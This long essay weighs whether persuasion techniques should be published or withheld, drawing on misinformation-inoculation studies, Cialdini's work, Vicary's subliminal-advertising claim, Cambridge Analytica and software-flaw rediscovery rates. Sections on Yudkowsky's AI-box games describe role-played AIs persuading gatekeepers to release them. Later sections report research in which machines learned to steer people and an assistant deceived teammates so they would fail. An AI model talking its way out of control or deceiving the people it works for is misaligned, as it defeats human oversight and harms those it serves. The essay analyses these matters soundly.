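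A larger analysis was more favourable. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discernment. According to a passage that Stafford quotes in *Helping people spot misinformation*, they did so "without inducing response bias", meaning without making people more inclined to call everything false. Sander van der Linden, who helped to develop *Bad News* and the YouTube videos, and Stephan Lewandowsky, who worked on the videos, are both co-authors of the analysis, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

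The evidence better supports a small average gain in discernment than a large one. Researchers still disagree about how much distrust comes with that gain, and the amount probably depends on the lesson and the test.

General distrust is sometimes useful anyway. Suppose a lesson makes someone 15 percentage points less likely to believe any message, true or false. If 90 of the next 100 messages are true, she will wrongly reject about 13 or 14 more true messages and believe only one or two fewer false ones. If 90 are false, the figures are reversed. News from established outlets is closer to the first case. Calls from strangers who want her to move her savings are closer to the second, and there refusing every caller protects her better than any skill at telling honest callers from crooks.

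Suspicion can also be selective. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "myside bias", the tendency to accept whatever suits one's existing views, from discernment and from the general threshold for believing things. A partisan who has learned the institute's seven devices might find all of them in her opponents' speeches and none in her own side's. Her average level of trust could then stay the same while her judgement got worse.

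### The misinformation playbook

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (October 2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues tried to teach persuasion techniques without spreading distrust. They began with 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. They used a language model to catalogue the persuasion strategies in these claims and sort them into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of claims. Conspiracy theories, appeals to fear and fabricated information tended to occur together.

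The researchers then randomly assigned 749 American adults to receive one of four briefings or none. The full briefing described the 13 groups and gave participants practice at spotting them in three claims. It also reminded them that a claim is not false merely because it uses a persuasion strategy. Everyone then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

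On average, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80, and 0.04 points for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the briefing did not cause the cynicism that the institute's critics had feared.

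The result for unfamiliar topics makes sense, because someone who knows the facts does not need to judge a claim by its style. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have affected their answers. More people also dropped out of the briefings on strategies than out of the others, so those who finished may have been keener than average. Even when they explained their ratings of false claims, only 4.1 per cent of their explanations named one of the strategies, compared with 1.3 per cent among people who had no briefing.

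The reminder seems to matter, though the evidence comes mainly from language models. Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to models simulating American adults. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it became better at telling true claims from false ones. Guo and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment with people, in which a lesson about emotional manipulation improved discernment only when the researchers also prompted participants to think about accuracy.

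But tests on simulated readers can badly overstate the benefit. The full briefing improved the discernment of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, as a simulated reader, by 1.29 points on the same scale, more than five times the average gain in people.

### The illusion of invulnerability

Even good training in spotting a technique will not help readers who think only other people need it. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements that used a real authority from those that used a fake one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. The training made the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. In a second experiment, the effect extended to new advertisements and persisted outside the laboratory.

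The third experiment tested whether showing people their own vulnerability helped. Some participants said how convincing they found an advertisement, then learned that if it had convinced them at all, a fake expert had fooled them. Others were only told that they were vulnerable. The training worked best for participants who had seen that the trick worked on them, and simply telling people they were vulnerable helped much less. People readily accept that advertising influences the public but believe that they themselves are exceptions.

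This finding helps in judging a common reason for keeping a successful persuasion transcript private, as Yudkowsky has done with his AI-box experiments. The worry is that readers would conclude that the persuasion could not have worked on them, and they probably would. A reader sees somebody else lose the argument, knows how the conversation ends, has nothing at stake and can stop to think after every line. She will find the point where she would have objected, but the persuader cannot respond to her objection.

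Some of those readers would be right, because a message that persuades one person often fails with another. The others would have learned little about their own weaknesses. But people who have never seen the transcript are also likely to think themselves hard to fool, so keeping it private does not remove the illusion. The worry is a good reason to expect little protection from publishing a bare transcript, which lowers *B*. It would be a reason to expect harm only if reading the transcript made people less careful, which Sagarin and colleagues did not test.

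An author who wants readers to take a technique seriously could let them respond to a harmless example before she explains the trick. This takes more work than just describing the technique, and readers who already suspect a trick may answer more warily.

### Warnings that an AI wrote the message

Warning people about the source of a message would be simpler than teaching them persuasion techniques. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether such a warning works in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its source. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed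 the label they saw, but it made no significant difference to how much they changed their minds.

Esther Boissin and colleagues found much the same in live conversations, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025). A chatbot argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held. It reduced their confidence in the belief by similar amounts whether researchers had described it as an AI or a human expert.

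A label of this kind leaves out what, if anything, is wrong with a message. The chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people largely by supplying relevant claims, and a true claim is just as strong when a machine supplies it, so readers who ignored the label may have been judging sensibly. Labels could matter more when the lie is about who is speaking, as when a lonely man believes that the woman writing to him every night is real. Experiments on policy messages and conspiracy theories are poor evidence of whether labels would help in such cases.

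### Defence manuals in the hands of persuaders

Robert Cialdini, one of Sagarin's co-authors, wrote the best-known guide to resisting persuasion long before those experiments. In *Influence* (1984) he described himself as having always been an easy mark for salespeople and fundraisers. To learn their methods, he took their training courses without revealing that he was a psychologist. The book explains six principles, including people's tendency to return favours, defer to authority and want what is scarce, and advises readers on how to protect themselves from each. Marketers adopted it as a textbook. It has sold millions of copies, and Cialdini later built a business teaching companies to use its principles.

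The reception of Cialdini's book shows why learning a technique can help persuaders much more than it protects their targets. A salesman can practise what he has read on every customer and see what works, whereas a customer may read the book once and have to recall the technique two years later, while a friendly man offers her a discount that ends tonight. However, Cialdini learned much of his material from people who were already teaching it to recruits, so the book made less difference to salesmanship than its popularity among marketers suggests. It added a clear arrangement of methods that had been scattered among many trades.

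Guo and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their playbook, which borrows six of Cialdini's principles, and they released some of their materials only on request. To test the risk, they had a language model write 2,000 false claims, some with guidance from the playbook and some without, and asked simulated readers to rate them. The average believability rating rose from 2.68 without guidance to 2.94 with the best guidance, still below the 3.13 for claims that had actually circulated about the same events. Simulated readers who had received the full briefing rated the guided claims 0.32 points lower than unbriefed readers rated the unguided ones.

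This evidence concerns a machine's use of a playbook and does not establish that people who learn to resist manipulation become better manipulators. Players of *Bad News* practise deceiving an imaginary audience, but the studies described above measured how they judged news, not how well they could mislead anyone. The coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are a closer comparison. They were already experts, and studying the AI's methods did not make them measurably more persuasive.

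In the playbook simulation, the defence was stronger than the attack, but it protected only readers who had the briefing. If every false claim were written with the playbook's help, about 45 per cent of readers would need the briefing to bring average belief back to its starting level. Human readers would probably do worse. The full briefing lowered their belief in false claims by only 0.23 points, so if the attacker's gain of 0.26 points were the same for them, briefing every reader would not quite cancel it. Guo and colleagues did not measure that gain with human readers, and it might shrink as much as the defence did.

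## What secrecy does to credibility

An author who claims to know a powerful persuasion technique but won't show it to anyone is asking readers to believe, without evidence, that it works and that it is too dangerous to publish. Some won't believe her, and their doubt adds to *C*, the drawbacks of secrecy. The fourth premise fails if *C* is larger than the harm that withholding prevents.

The AI-box experiments are the best-known example. Yudkowsky reports that he talked several people into releasing an imaginary AI after they had resolved not to, and he has never revealed how.

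### The AI-box experiments

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers sealed it inside a computer and exchanged only text with it. He answered that the AI would persuade its makers to let it out. When one person insisted that no words could make him release it, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself. They would type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours, and if the other player, the gatekeeper, had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10.

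Yudkowsky described the game on his website in 2002, after winning it against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, the second time for $20. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he wrote that people later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games on those terms, won one, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

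Before the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules, and says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, and a gatekeeper who releases the AI by mistake has not lost. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. Neither player may ever reveal anything except the outcome, unless both consent.

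Other people have since reported wins for the AI. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes Tuxedage's two victories in 2013 against a LessWrong user called SoundLogic, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage had lost a game that January and lost two more later in September. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player describes giving in. Tuxedage still thought that gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions statistical anomalies.

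### Why the players keep the logs secret

Yudkowsky keeps the logs secret mainly because he thinks readers would decide the winning argument could not have worked on them. The illusion of invulnerability makes this reaction likely. One of Tuxedage's commenters added that such readers forget that a different gatekeeper might have faced a different approach.

This worry is about whether people would learn the lesson from the demonstration, and secrecy may not help. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes a forum user who concluded that either the tests were faked or Yudkowsky was "some kind of evil genius". Someone who suspects the tests were faked can ignore the lesson as easily as someone who believes they would have held out themselves.

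Another reason for secrecy is privacy. The rules let the AI player use trickery, and the gatekeeper be stubborn, without fear of embarrassment. This is ordinary confidentiality, like a researcher's promise to an interviewee, and the players can waive it. But it may also make the AI player more likely to win. A guard who released a real AI would have to explain himself to his colleagues, whereas a gatekeeper in the game knows that nobody will read why he gave in, so he may give in more easily.

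Supporters of secrecy also argue that a log could distress onlookers and show readers how to distress other people. Only these two reasons make the log an information hazard. Tuxedage seems to have taken the second danger seriously, and cut short one piece of advice to AI players because elaborating on it felt dangerous.

A warning at the top of the page would deal with much of the distress to onlookers. A log's usefulness as a tool depends on whether the words that persuaded one gatekeeper would persuade anybody else. Tuxedage doubts that there is any easy, universal way of controlling people. If that is right, one log would make a poor manual, although a large collection might reveal a pattern.

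### Fraud, side payments and flawed rules

Outsiders cannot rule out fraud because they cannot read the logs. An AI player might have secretly paid the gatekeeper, or a gatekeeper who already feared AI might have agreed to report a loss so that others would take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone or otherwise violating the spirit of the experiment, but someone who had cheated would also deny it.

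There are reasons to doubt that the wins were faked. Under the published rules, the gatekeeper announces that the AI has won, so faking a win would require both players to lie. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who favoured keeping an AI in a box, and they had no obvious motive to help him discredit the idea. In the later game that he won for high stakes, the gatekeeper stood to lose money. He also volunteered his two defeats, which many readers would not otherwise have heard about.

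A LessWrong commenter reported having read the log of Tuxedage's winning game against SoundLogic and said that both players had kept to the rules. If the commenter was honest, the game was not invented and nobody broke the rules in a way the log would show, though the log would not show a payment arranged elsewhere. SoundLogic also wrote afterwards that, on reflection, he no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, which would be a strange thing to say if he had colluded to make the AI look persuasive.

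A flawed design is harder to rule out than fraud. Some critics think the rules favour the AI because the gatekeeper must stay and engage with it, whereas a real guard could walk away. A gatekeeper might then give in because he is exhausted or wants to end an unpleasant conversation, which would reveal little about persuasion. Tuxedage's version of the rules also forbids the gatekeeper from doing anything else during the game or giving one-letter replies to messages he has not read. A reader with the log could see whether these rules had decided the result. Without it, she would have to think of every possible flaw and ask the players about each one, and they might disagree with her about what counts as a flaw.

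Defenders answer that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper in some respects. He has to hold out for only two hours, while real guards might have to hold out for years, and his opponent is human. But he knows that no machine will escape if he gives in. These differences do not cancel out neatly, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Still, the results weaken the claim he set out to attack, that no words could persuade a resolute person.

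### Missing logs and missing warnings

Several players have published logs of games the AI lost, but logs of games it won almost always stay private. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Gatekeepers who win like to show off, and they have no secret method to protect because they only have to keep refusing. An AI player who publishes a winning log may find the same approach useless next time, and the defeated gatekeeper may be embarrassed.

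The result is a misleading public record. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI wins 3 games out of 20, and that the players publish 10 of the 17 logs in which it loses and none of the logs in which it wins. Someone who reads every published log will see ten losses and may conclude that the AI never wins. Readers could also overestimate how often it wins. If people don't mention their failed attempts, three well-known wins could come from three hundred games without outsiders knowing.

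One LessWrong user compared Yudkowsky's method to a conjuring trick. Conjurors avoid repeating a trick too often before the same audience and stop while they are ahead, whereas scientists repeat a demonstration as often as necessary and explain how they did it. Yudkowsky stopped after two defeats in a row. The comparison fairly describes what outsiders can check, but he gave a believable personal reason for stopping, and someone who finds a game unpleasant has no duty to keep playing it. His defeats do not prove his honesty, since, as another user pointed out, jugglers sometimes drop a ball on purpose to show how difficult the act is.

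Secrecy also prevents anyone from studying a successful argument to learn how to resist it. A laboratory that had to confine a dangerous AI would presumably want its guards to study every known case in which a guard gave in. The players could show their logs to the guards without publishing them. The logs would need to be taught carefully, because a more capable AI could use an argument that appears in none of them, and guards who had memorised the old arguments might become overconfident.

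### How far an unseen log should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how much secrecy reduces credibility. Suppose that before hearing any evidence, an outsider gives a probability of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to the hypothesis that an AI player won by words alone, within the rules, against a gatekeeper who sincerely meant to refuse.

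The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is to appear if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If she would expect to hear of a win 60 per cent of the time when there had been a genuine win and 20 per cent of the time when there had not, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds. All the ratios in the table are invented.

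| What she has to go on | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players' report, with the log secret | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43 per cent |
| The same report, with a trustworthy reader vouching for the log | 8 | 2 to 1 | 67 per cent |
| The published log, which supports the report | 20 | 5 to 1 | 83 per cent |

With these figures, the report more than doubles her probability that the win was genuine, even though the log is secret. She still thinks it probably was not, whereas publication would have left her fairly sure that it was. Letting a single trustworthy person read the log raises her probability by 24 of the 40 percentage points that separate secrecy from publication.

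Two independent secret reports with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 9 and a probability of about 69 per cent. Reports of AI-box games add less than this because they are not independent. The players use similar rules and often belong to the same community, so a fault in the rules that explains one win may well explain the next.

Refusing to publish is weak evidence of fraud by itself, because players who agree on secrecy before they start will keep quiet whether or not the win is genuine. It would be more suspicious if a player promised to release a log and then changed his mind after winning.

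### James Vicary's popcorn

Secrecy has protected at least one famous claim about persuasion that turned out to be worthless. In September 1957 James Vicary announced that he could influence people with messages too brief for them to notice. *How a Publicity Blitz Created The Myth of Subliminal Advertising* (Rogers, 1992) describes him as an unemployed market researcher. He said he had tested a device on thousands of cinemagoers in Fort Lee, New Jersey. It flashed "Eat Popcorn" or "Drink Coke" for a third of a millisecond every five seconds during the film. By his account, popcorn sales rose by almost 58 per cent and Coke sales by 18 per cent.

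Advertisers and psychologists repeatedly asked Vicary to publish the study. Vokey's *Subliminal Messages* recounts that the nearest thing to a report that ever appeared was an uncritical summary in a magazine for high-school students. Rogers says Vicary excused the lack of detail by saying the research was part of a patent application. The excuse was respectable, because inventors often have good commercial reasons for secrecy, and it let him keep making the claim without showing any data.

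The public was alarmed anyway. Within months, 41 per cent of Americans surveyed had heard of subliminal advertising. Britain and Australia banned it, and the American broadcasters' association forbade its members to use it.

An independent research company ran a controlled trial of Vicary's machine and found no increase in sales of either product. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme, but telephone calls did not increase. About 500 viewers wrote in to guess the hidden message. None guessed correctly, but almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had read about the popcorn.

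In a 1962 interview, Vicary said that his company had done no research beyond what it needed to file a patent, and that the amount of data he had was "too small to be meaningful". Vokey reads this as a confession that Vicary made up the study. Vicary's words don't go quite that far, but they can't be reconciled with six weeks of tests on thousands of people. Despite this admission, by the 1980s more than 80 per cent of Americans knew the term, and about 70 per cent of those believed that the technique increased sales.

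Withholding Vicary's method from the public would have protected nobody, and would have helped him by making the method look dangerous. His critics only needed to measure whether it worked, which they could do even if he kept the details to himself.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that sold American campaigns a way of targeting voters by their predicted personalities. It became notorious in 2018, when the public learned that it had bought data harvested through a Facebook quiz. About 300,000 people took the quiz, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The company's leaders made large claims about its influence, and outsiders could not inspect the models behind those claims.

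The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, seized the company's equipment under warrant and examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In a final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the company had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software, and that none of its work amounted to proprietary technology. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people in their training data, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else.

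The company had advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. The investigators thought this might be an exaggeration. The most detailed set in their partial list held 3,000 pieces on each of 100 million people. They also found internal messages in which staff doubted how reliable the predictions were and worried about the gap between the company's public statements and its real work.

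None of this measures how many votes the company changed, and the letter does not claim that it does. A large effect is unlikely, since other research suggests that campaign advertising changes very few votes in general elections. But while the models were private, neither the company's clients nor its critics had much reason to play down its powers, because clients wanted to believe they had bought something effective and critics had a bigger scandal if voters were helpless. The misuse of personal data was real whether or not the persuasion worked, and the ICO fined Facebook £500,000.

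The regulator had a milder version of the same problem when it reported its findings. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) records the MP Kevin Brennan asking Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, why Parliament had received a letter instead of a full report. He pointed out that the letter played down the company's ties to a Canadian contractor, AggregateIQ, without giving the analysis behind this, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had said the contractor used the company's data. Denham stood by her conclusion and offered to explain it to the committee in private. She may well have been right, but the public had to take her word for it, just as it had once had to trust the company.

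### Why suppression attracts attention

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information spreads it more widely. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house that hardly anyone had looked at. The lawsuit made the photograph famous. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk had a similar result.

Suppression can backfire. A dispute over censorship makes a good story even if the hidden material is dull, and the effort to hide something suggests that it is worth finding. Censorship also angers people, some of whom pass the material on out of spite. An author who withholds her own work avoids most of that anger because she silences nobody else, but material that people know she is withholding still looks valuable. After Tuxedage's win, one LessWrong user offered an extra $100 for another victory with a published log. Tuxedage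 doubled the basic fee for a game from $150 to $300, citing the demand. Part of that interest was in the win itself, and people might have been just as keen if they could have read the log.

It is hard to estimate how often suppression backfires, because people hear about the failures but not the successes. Google receives vast numbers of requests to remove links, and almost none become famous. But suppression can backfire without attracting wide attention. When a diving company sued the owners of a scuba forum over complaints about its equipment, the news reached few people besides divers, who were the company's customers. Similarly, a fraud technique can do a lot of harm even if only a few hundred fraudsters learn that it exists.

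The risk that withholding a method will draw attention to it depends on how the author withholds it. If she leaves it out of an article without mentioning it, few readers will look for it, and she has made no claim that needs checking. But if she advertises an astonishing result and refuses to explain it, people have reason to search for the method and to doubt that it exists. Yudkowsky could not have stayed quiet about his games, because he wanted the results to change people's minds.

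### Who benefits from a secret

Kantrowitz saw the status that insiders gain from secrets as a motive for finding secrecy necessary. Secrecy also protects their decisions from criticism by outsiders who might have spotted a mistake. Insiders usually decide whether secrecy is needed, and they can be sincere in deciding that it is, because people easily come to believe in a rule that benefits them.

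Something similar can happen to someone who keeps a persuasion technique secret. A forum user quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* called Yudkowsky "the scariest person the internet has ever introduced me to". Publishing a log could hardly have improved that reputation and might have damaged it. One of Tuxedage's commenters suspected that players hide their logs because the winning arguments look weak in retrospect. There is no evidence that vanity or embarrassment was the real motive in either case, and Yudkowsky stated his reasons openly before anybody knew who would win. But even without proof of bad faith, Kantrowitz's point is a reason to let someone who gains nothing from the secret judge whether it is needed.

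### Earning trust without publishing everything

As partial remedies, Yudkowsky suggested that the players announce the game and the stakes on a public forum beforehand, and that a defeated gatekeeper confirm the result in a digitally signed message. Hal Finney, a computer scientist who read the rules, proposed that outsiders also question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer him reasons to keep the AI confined. They could then judge how committed he was, and would be more impressed if he changed his mind.

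Announcing every game in advance would also help solve the problem of missing logs, as long as the players reported every result. Outsiders would then know that an AI player had won, say, 3 games out of 20, even if they never read the logs. To guard against tampering, the players could publish a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single letter. Nobody could learn anything useful about the conversation from the code, but if the players released the log years later, anyone could check that it was the original.

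A reader who vouches for a log is more convincing if the sceptics chose her and she says what she checked. Reporting only that the participants followed the rules doesn't show whether the gatekeeper was trying to resist, or whether he gave in because of an argument or because he wanted to go to bed. A good reviewer could answer both questions without describing the winning approach.

When researchers claim that a technique works on many people, a controlled experiment can replace most of the trust readers would otherwise have to place in them. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their 2026 experiments in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result or change the question afterwards. Their software randomly assigned participants to a persuader or to an AI that chatted about something neutral. An Oxford ethics committee and a research board at the UK AI Security Institute approved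 the work. The researchers withheld almost all of the conversations, so outsiders have to trust them about the contents, but not about whether the comparison was fair or what they had set out to measure.

An author with a secret technique could go further and let an independent team run the comparison. She would use the technique on volunteers the team had chosen at random, the team would measure the results, and only the size of the effect would be published. The team would have to see the method to protect the volunteers. An ethics committee would probably reject a technique that works by terrifying people, but for milder techniques, this test would show whether there is anything worth hiding. A positive result would also reveal to fraudsters that a working method exists, so she would have to decide whether being believed was worth that risk.

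## Whether others, or a superintelligence, would find the methods anyway

The sooner fraudsters would have found a secret technique themselves, the less they gain from learning that it exists or from seeing it published in full. If somebody else is going to discover it next month, an author who withholds it for years protects people for only a month.

Someone who thinks the methods will come out anyway denies the second premise of the case for withholding, which is that publication makes the harm appreciably more likely or sooner.

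### The 2013 debate

The argument came up on LessWrong in the discussion of Tuxedage's AI-box victories, where one reader gave two reasons for releasing the logs. First, if people kept playing, a log of an AI victory would eventually become public, and if the gatekeeper in it had fallen for a weaker approach than Tuxedage's, readers would find it even easier to believe they were immune. Second, people would one day have to guard real AIs, and they should be prepared for at least some of the strategies that those AIs "could conceivably discover independently".

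Others disputed both points. A leak was far from certain, because very few people play the game, fewer still win it as the AI, and the standard rules include secrecy. Another user doubted that reading a few logs would immunise anyone, and thought a guard would need something more like years of therapy, training in emotional endurance and practice at playing the AI.

Someone also proposed a film in which an AI talks its way out of confinement. One user liked the idea but worried that the more effective the film's tricks were, the better its audience would become at manipulating one another. When somebody replied that nobody could stop such a story from being written, he said he wasn't proposing to outlaw it, only asking whether the community should put a lot of effort into making an excellent one. That is the right answer to many claims of inevitability, because other people's freedom to do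 something does not settle whether you should do it first or better.

The two sides mostly worried about different users of the same method. The reader who wanted to prepare the guards was concerned that a future machine might use it, while the one who worried about the film was concerned that people who saw it in the cinema might.

### Who would be using the method

The argument that others would find the methods anyway is strongest for a superintelligence. A machine far better than any human at persuasion could presumably work out whatever a few hobbyists did, so hiding their logs would barely slow it down. But the same assumption weakens the case for publishing, since such a machine could also use arguments that appear in no log.

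The argument that a superintelligence would find the methods anyway has almost no force in the case of a fraudster working this year, because a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet can't supply him with a script. Someone who gives thieves the combination to a safe can't excuse himself by saying that a future machine will be able to open any safe. The harm from publishing a method depends on whether the fraudster, or someone who would share it with him, would soon have found it anyway.

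Today's AI systems fall somewhere between these cases. A chatbot may be able to apply a method it reads about but not invent it, and publication matters most for such a system. If the chatbot can already invent it, withholding the method does little to stop anyone who can get the chatbot to cooperate.

The 2013 thread also contains a little evidence that people can rediscover the methods. A commenter who knew of an AI victory in another game said that the winner had independently followed much of Tuxedage's advice. The same commenter was fairly confident that at least 0.01 per cent of the world's population, then about 700,000 people, could win as the AI. This is a guess based on a handful of games, but if it is anywhere near right, a determined person could work out the methods without seeing the logs.

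### How often two people find the same software flaw

Nobody has measured how often people independently invent the same persuasion technique. The best-measured comparison is software vulnerabilities, flaws in a program that let an outsider manipulate the computer running it. A government that finds one can keep it secret for spying or tell the program's makers so they can fix it. Secrecy is much riskier if criminals are likely to find the same flaw.

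Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined the records of four widely used pieces of software. They looked mainly at serious flaws and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws examined | Flaws with more than one finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8 per cent |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9 per cent |
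| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0 per cent |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5 per cent |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7 per cent |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper, which Schneier announced in July 2017 in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent within a year. The researchers then removed some of the Chrome duplicates after finding that Google's automatic testing system had reported the same flaw twice, or that one person had reported it repeatedly.

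In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries of security flaws came within a month of the first report. The Heartbleed flaw lay unnoticed in OpenSSL for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

Discoveries timed like this may not be fully independent, and Herr and his co-authors acknowledge that they can't be sure. When well-known researchers publish several flaws in one program, other people conclude that it is a good place to look for more. Because of this attention hazard, an author's own hints can lead others to her secret sooner.

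The true rate could also be higher than the one in the table. The records include only reports made before the repair became public, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it at all. But some people use aliases to report the same flaw several times and collect extra rewards, which inflates the count.

### Why another study found less overlap

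At about the same time, a RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), reported much lower figures. It used data on more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that a private group had collected over 14 years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the group's secret flaws in a typical year, and 0.87 per cent over 90 days. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half.

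The studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which any two parties had found the same flaw, while RAND measured how often the public found flaws already known to one skilled group, which was looking for flaws it could use in attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers search for different things with different techniques, and that automatic testing often finds different flaws from those a person finds by studying the code. Overlap should be higher among people who run the same automatic tool.

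Difficulty probably matters as well. Bugcrowd, a company that arranges rewards for people who report flaws, found duplicates for 16.9 per cent of the most serious ones and 28.1 per cent of those in the next tier. The RAND sample is also small, with accurate dates for only about 127 of its flaws. Its owners have kept the data private, so other researchers cannot check the result.

If the chance of rediscovery stayed at 12.7 per cent a year, others would find half of a collection of secrets in about five years, compared with nearly twelve years at 5.76 per cent. Real rates vary. When Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years as one period, the overlap was 40 per cent.

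A low rate of rediscovery does not by itself support withholding. Ablon and Bogart point out that the flaws may be very hard to find, or so numerous that two people seldom find the same one. The same ambiguity applies to persuasion techniques. If a psychologist's technique is hard to find, withholding it may hold fraudsters back for years. If hundreds of techniques work equally well, fraudsters may never find hers or need it. The second premise depends on whether they would find something as good, which a rate of exact rediscovery does not measure.

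Secrets can also get out through theft. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency. One of the flaws in its releases later made the WannaCry computer worm possible, and no rival had to rediscover it. Bostrom concludes from similar leaks in weapons research that if leaks prevent a country from staying more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemies, inventing new generations faster may only speed up both sides. A laboratory that develops ever stronger methods of persuasion and keeps each one secret could have the same problem.

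### How persuasion differs from software

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user. No similar fix exists for people, and the evidence on teaching them to recognise manipulation shows modest gains. Publishing a persuasion technique therefore protects people less than reporting a software flaw to its maker, even if others are just as likely to rediscover the technique as the flaw.

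People have also been searching for ways to persuade one another for as long as they have been able to talk, whereas Chrome first appeared in 2008. Any method simple enough to explain on one page has probably already occurred to some salesman or preacher. If a method really is new, most likely its effect is too small to notice in ordinary life, or it needs something that didn't exist before, such as a machine that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

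A new persuasion technique is also harder to recognize than a new software attack. An attacker can usually see whether an attack on a program worked, but someone who finds a slightly better way to ask for money may use it for years and attribute his success to charm. This slows rediscovery. It also keeps outsiders from noticing when it happens, since a fraudster has no company to report the technique to and has good reason to keep it secret.

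These differences pull in opposite directions, so no figure from software, including 12.7 per cent, is a reliable estimate of *q*, the probability of harm if the author stays silent. But as in software, rediscovery is common enough to take seriously and slow enough that the claim "they would find it anyway" needs evidence in each case.

### Machines that learned to steer people

There is already some evidence that machines can find ways of influencing people without being told how. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their systems in stages:

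1. They trained a neural network on records of how people behave in a simple task, until it could imitate their choices.
2. A second system practised against this imitation person, learning by trial and error which moves produced the behaviour the researchers had set as its target.
3. The trained system then faced real people.

In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward. The system controlled when each option would pay but had to put equal numbers of rewards on both, and it still got people to choose the target option about 70 per cent of the time. In another, participants had to press a button for one symbol but not for a different one. By changing only the order of the symbols, the system raised their errors by almost a quarter. The last experiment was an investment game, in which the system decided how much money to return to a human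 investor. It succeeded whether its target was to enrich itself or to share the money fairly.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) extended the idea to advice. Three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team, and the people didn't know that the assistant's purpose was to make them fail. One version of *Learning to Lie* (2025) used a psychological model in which trust depends on how often a partner has been right. The average level of trust in that model is

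(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ) / (2 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ + *w*ᶠ*n*ᶠ)

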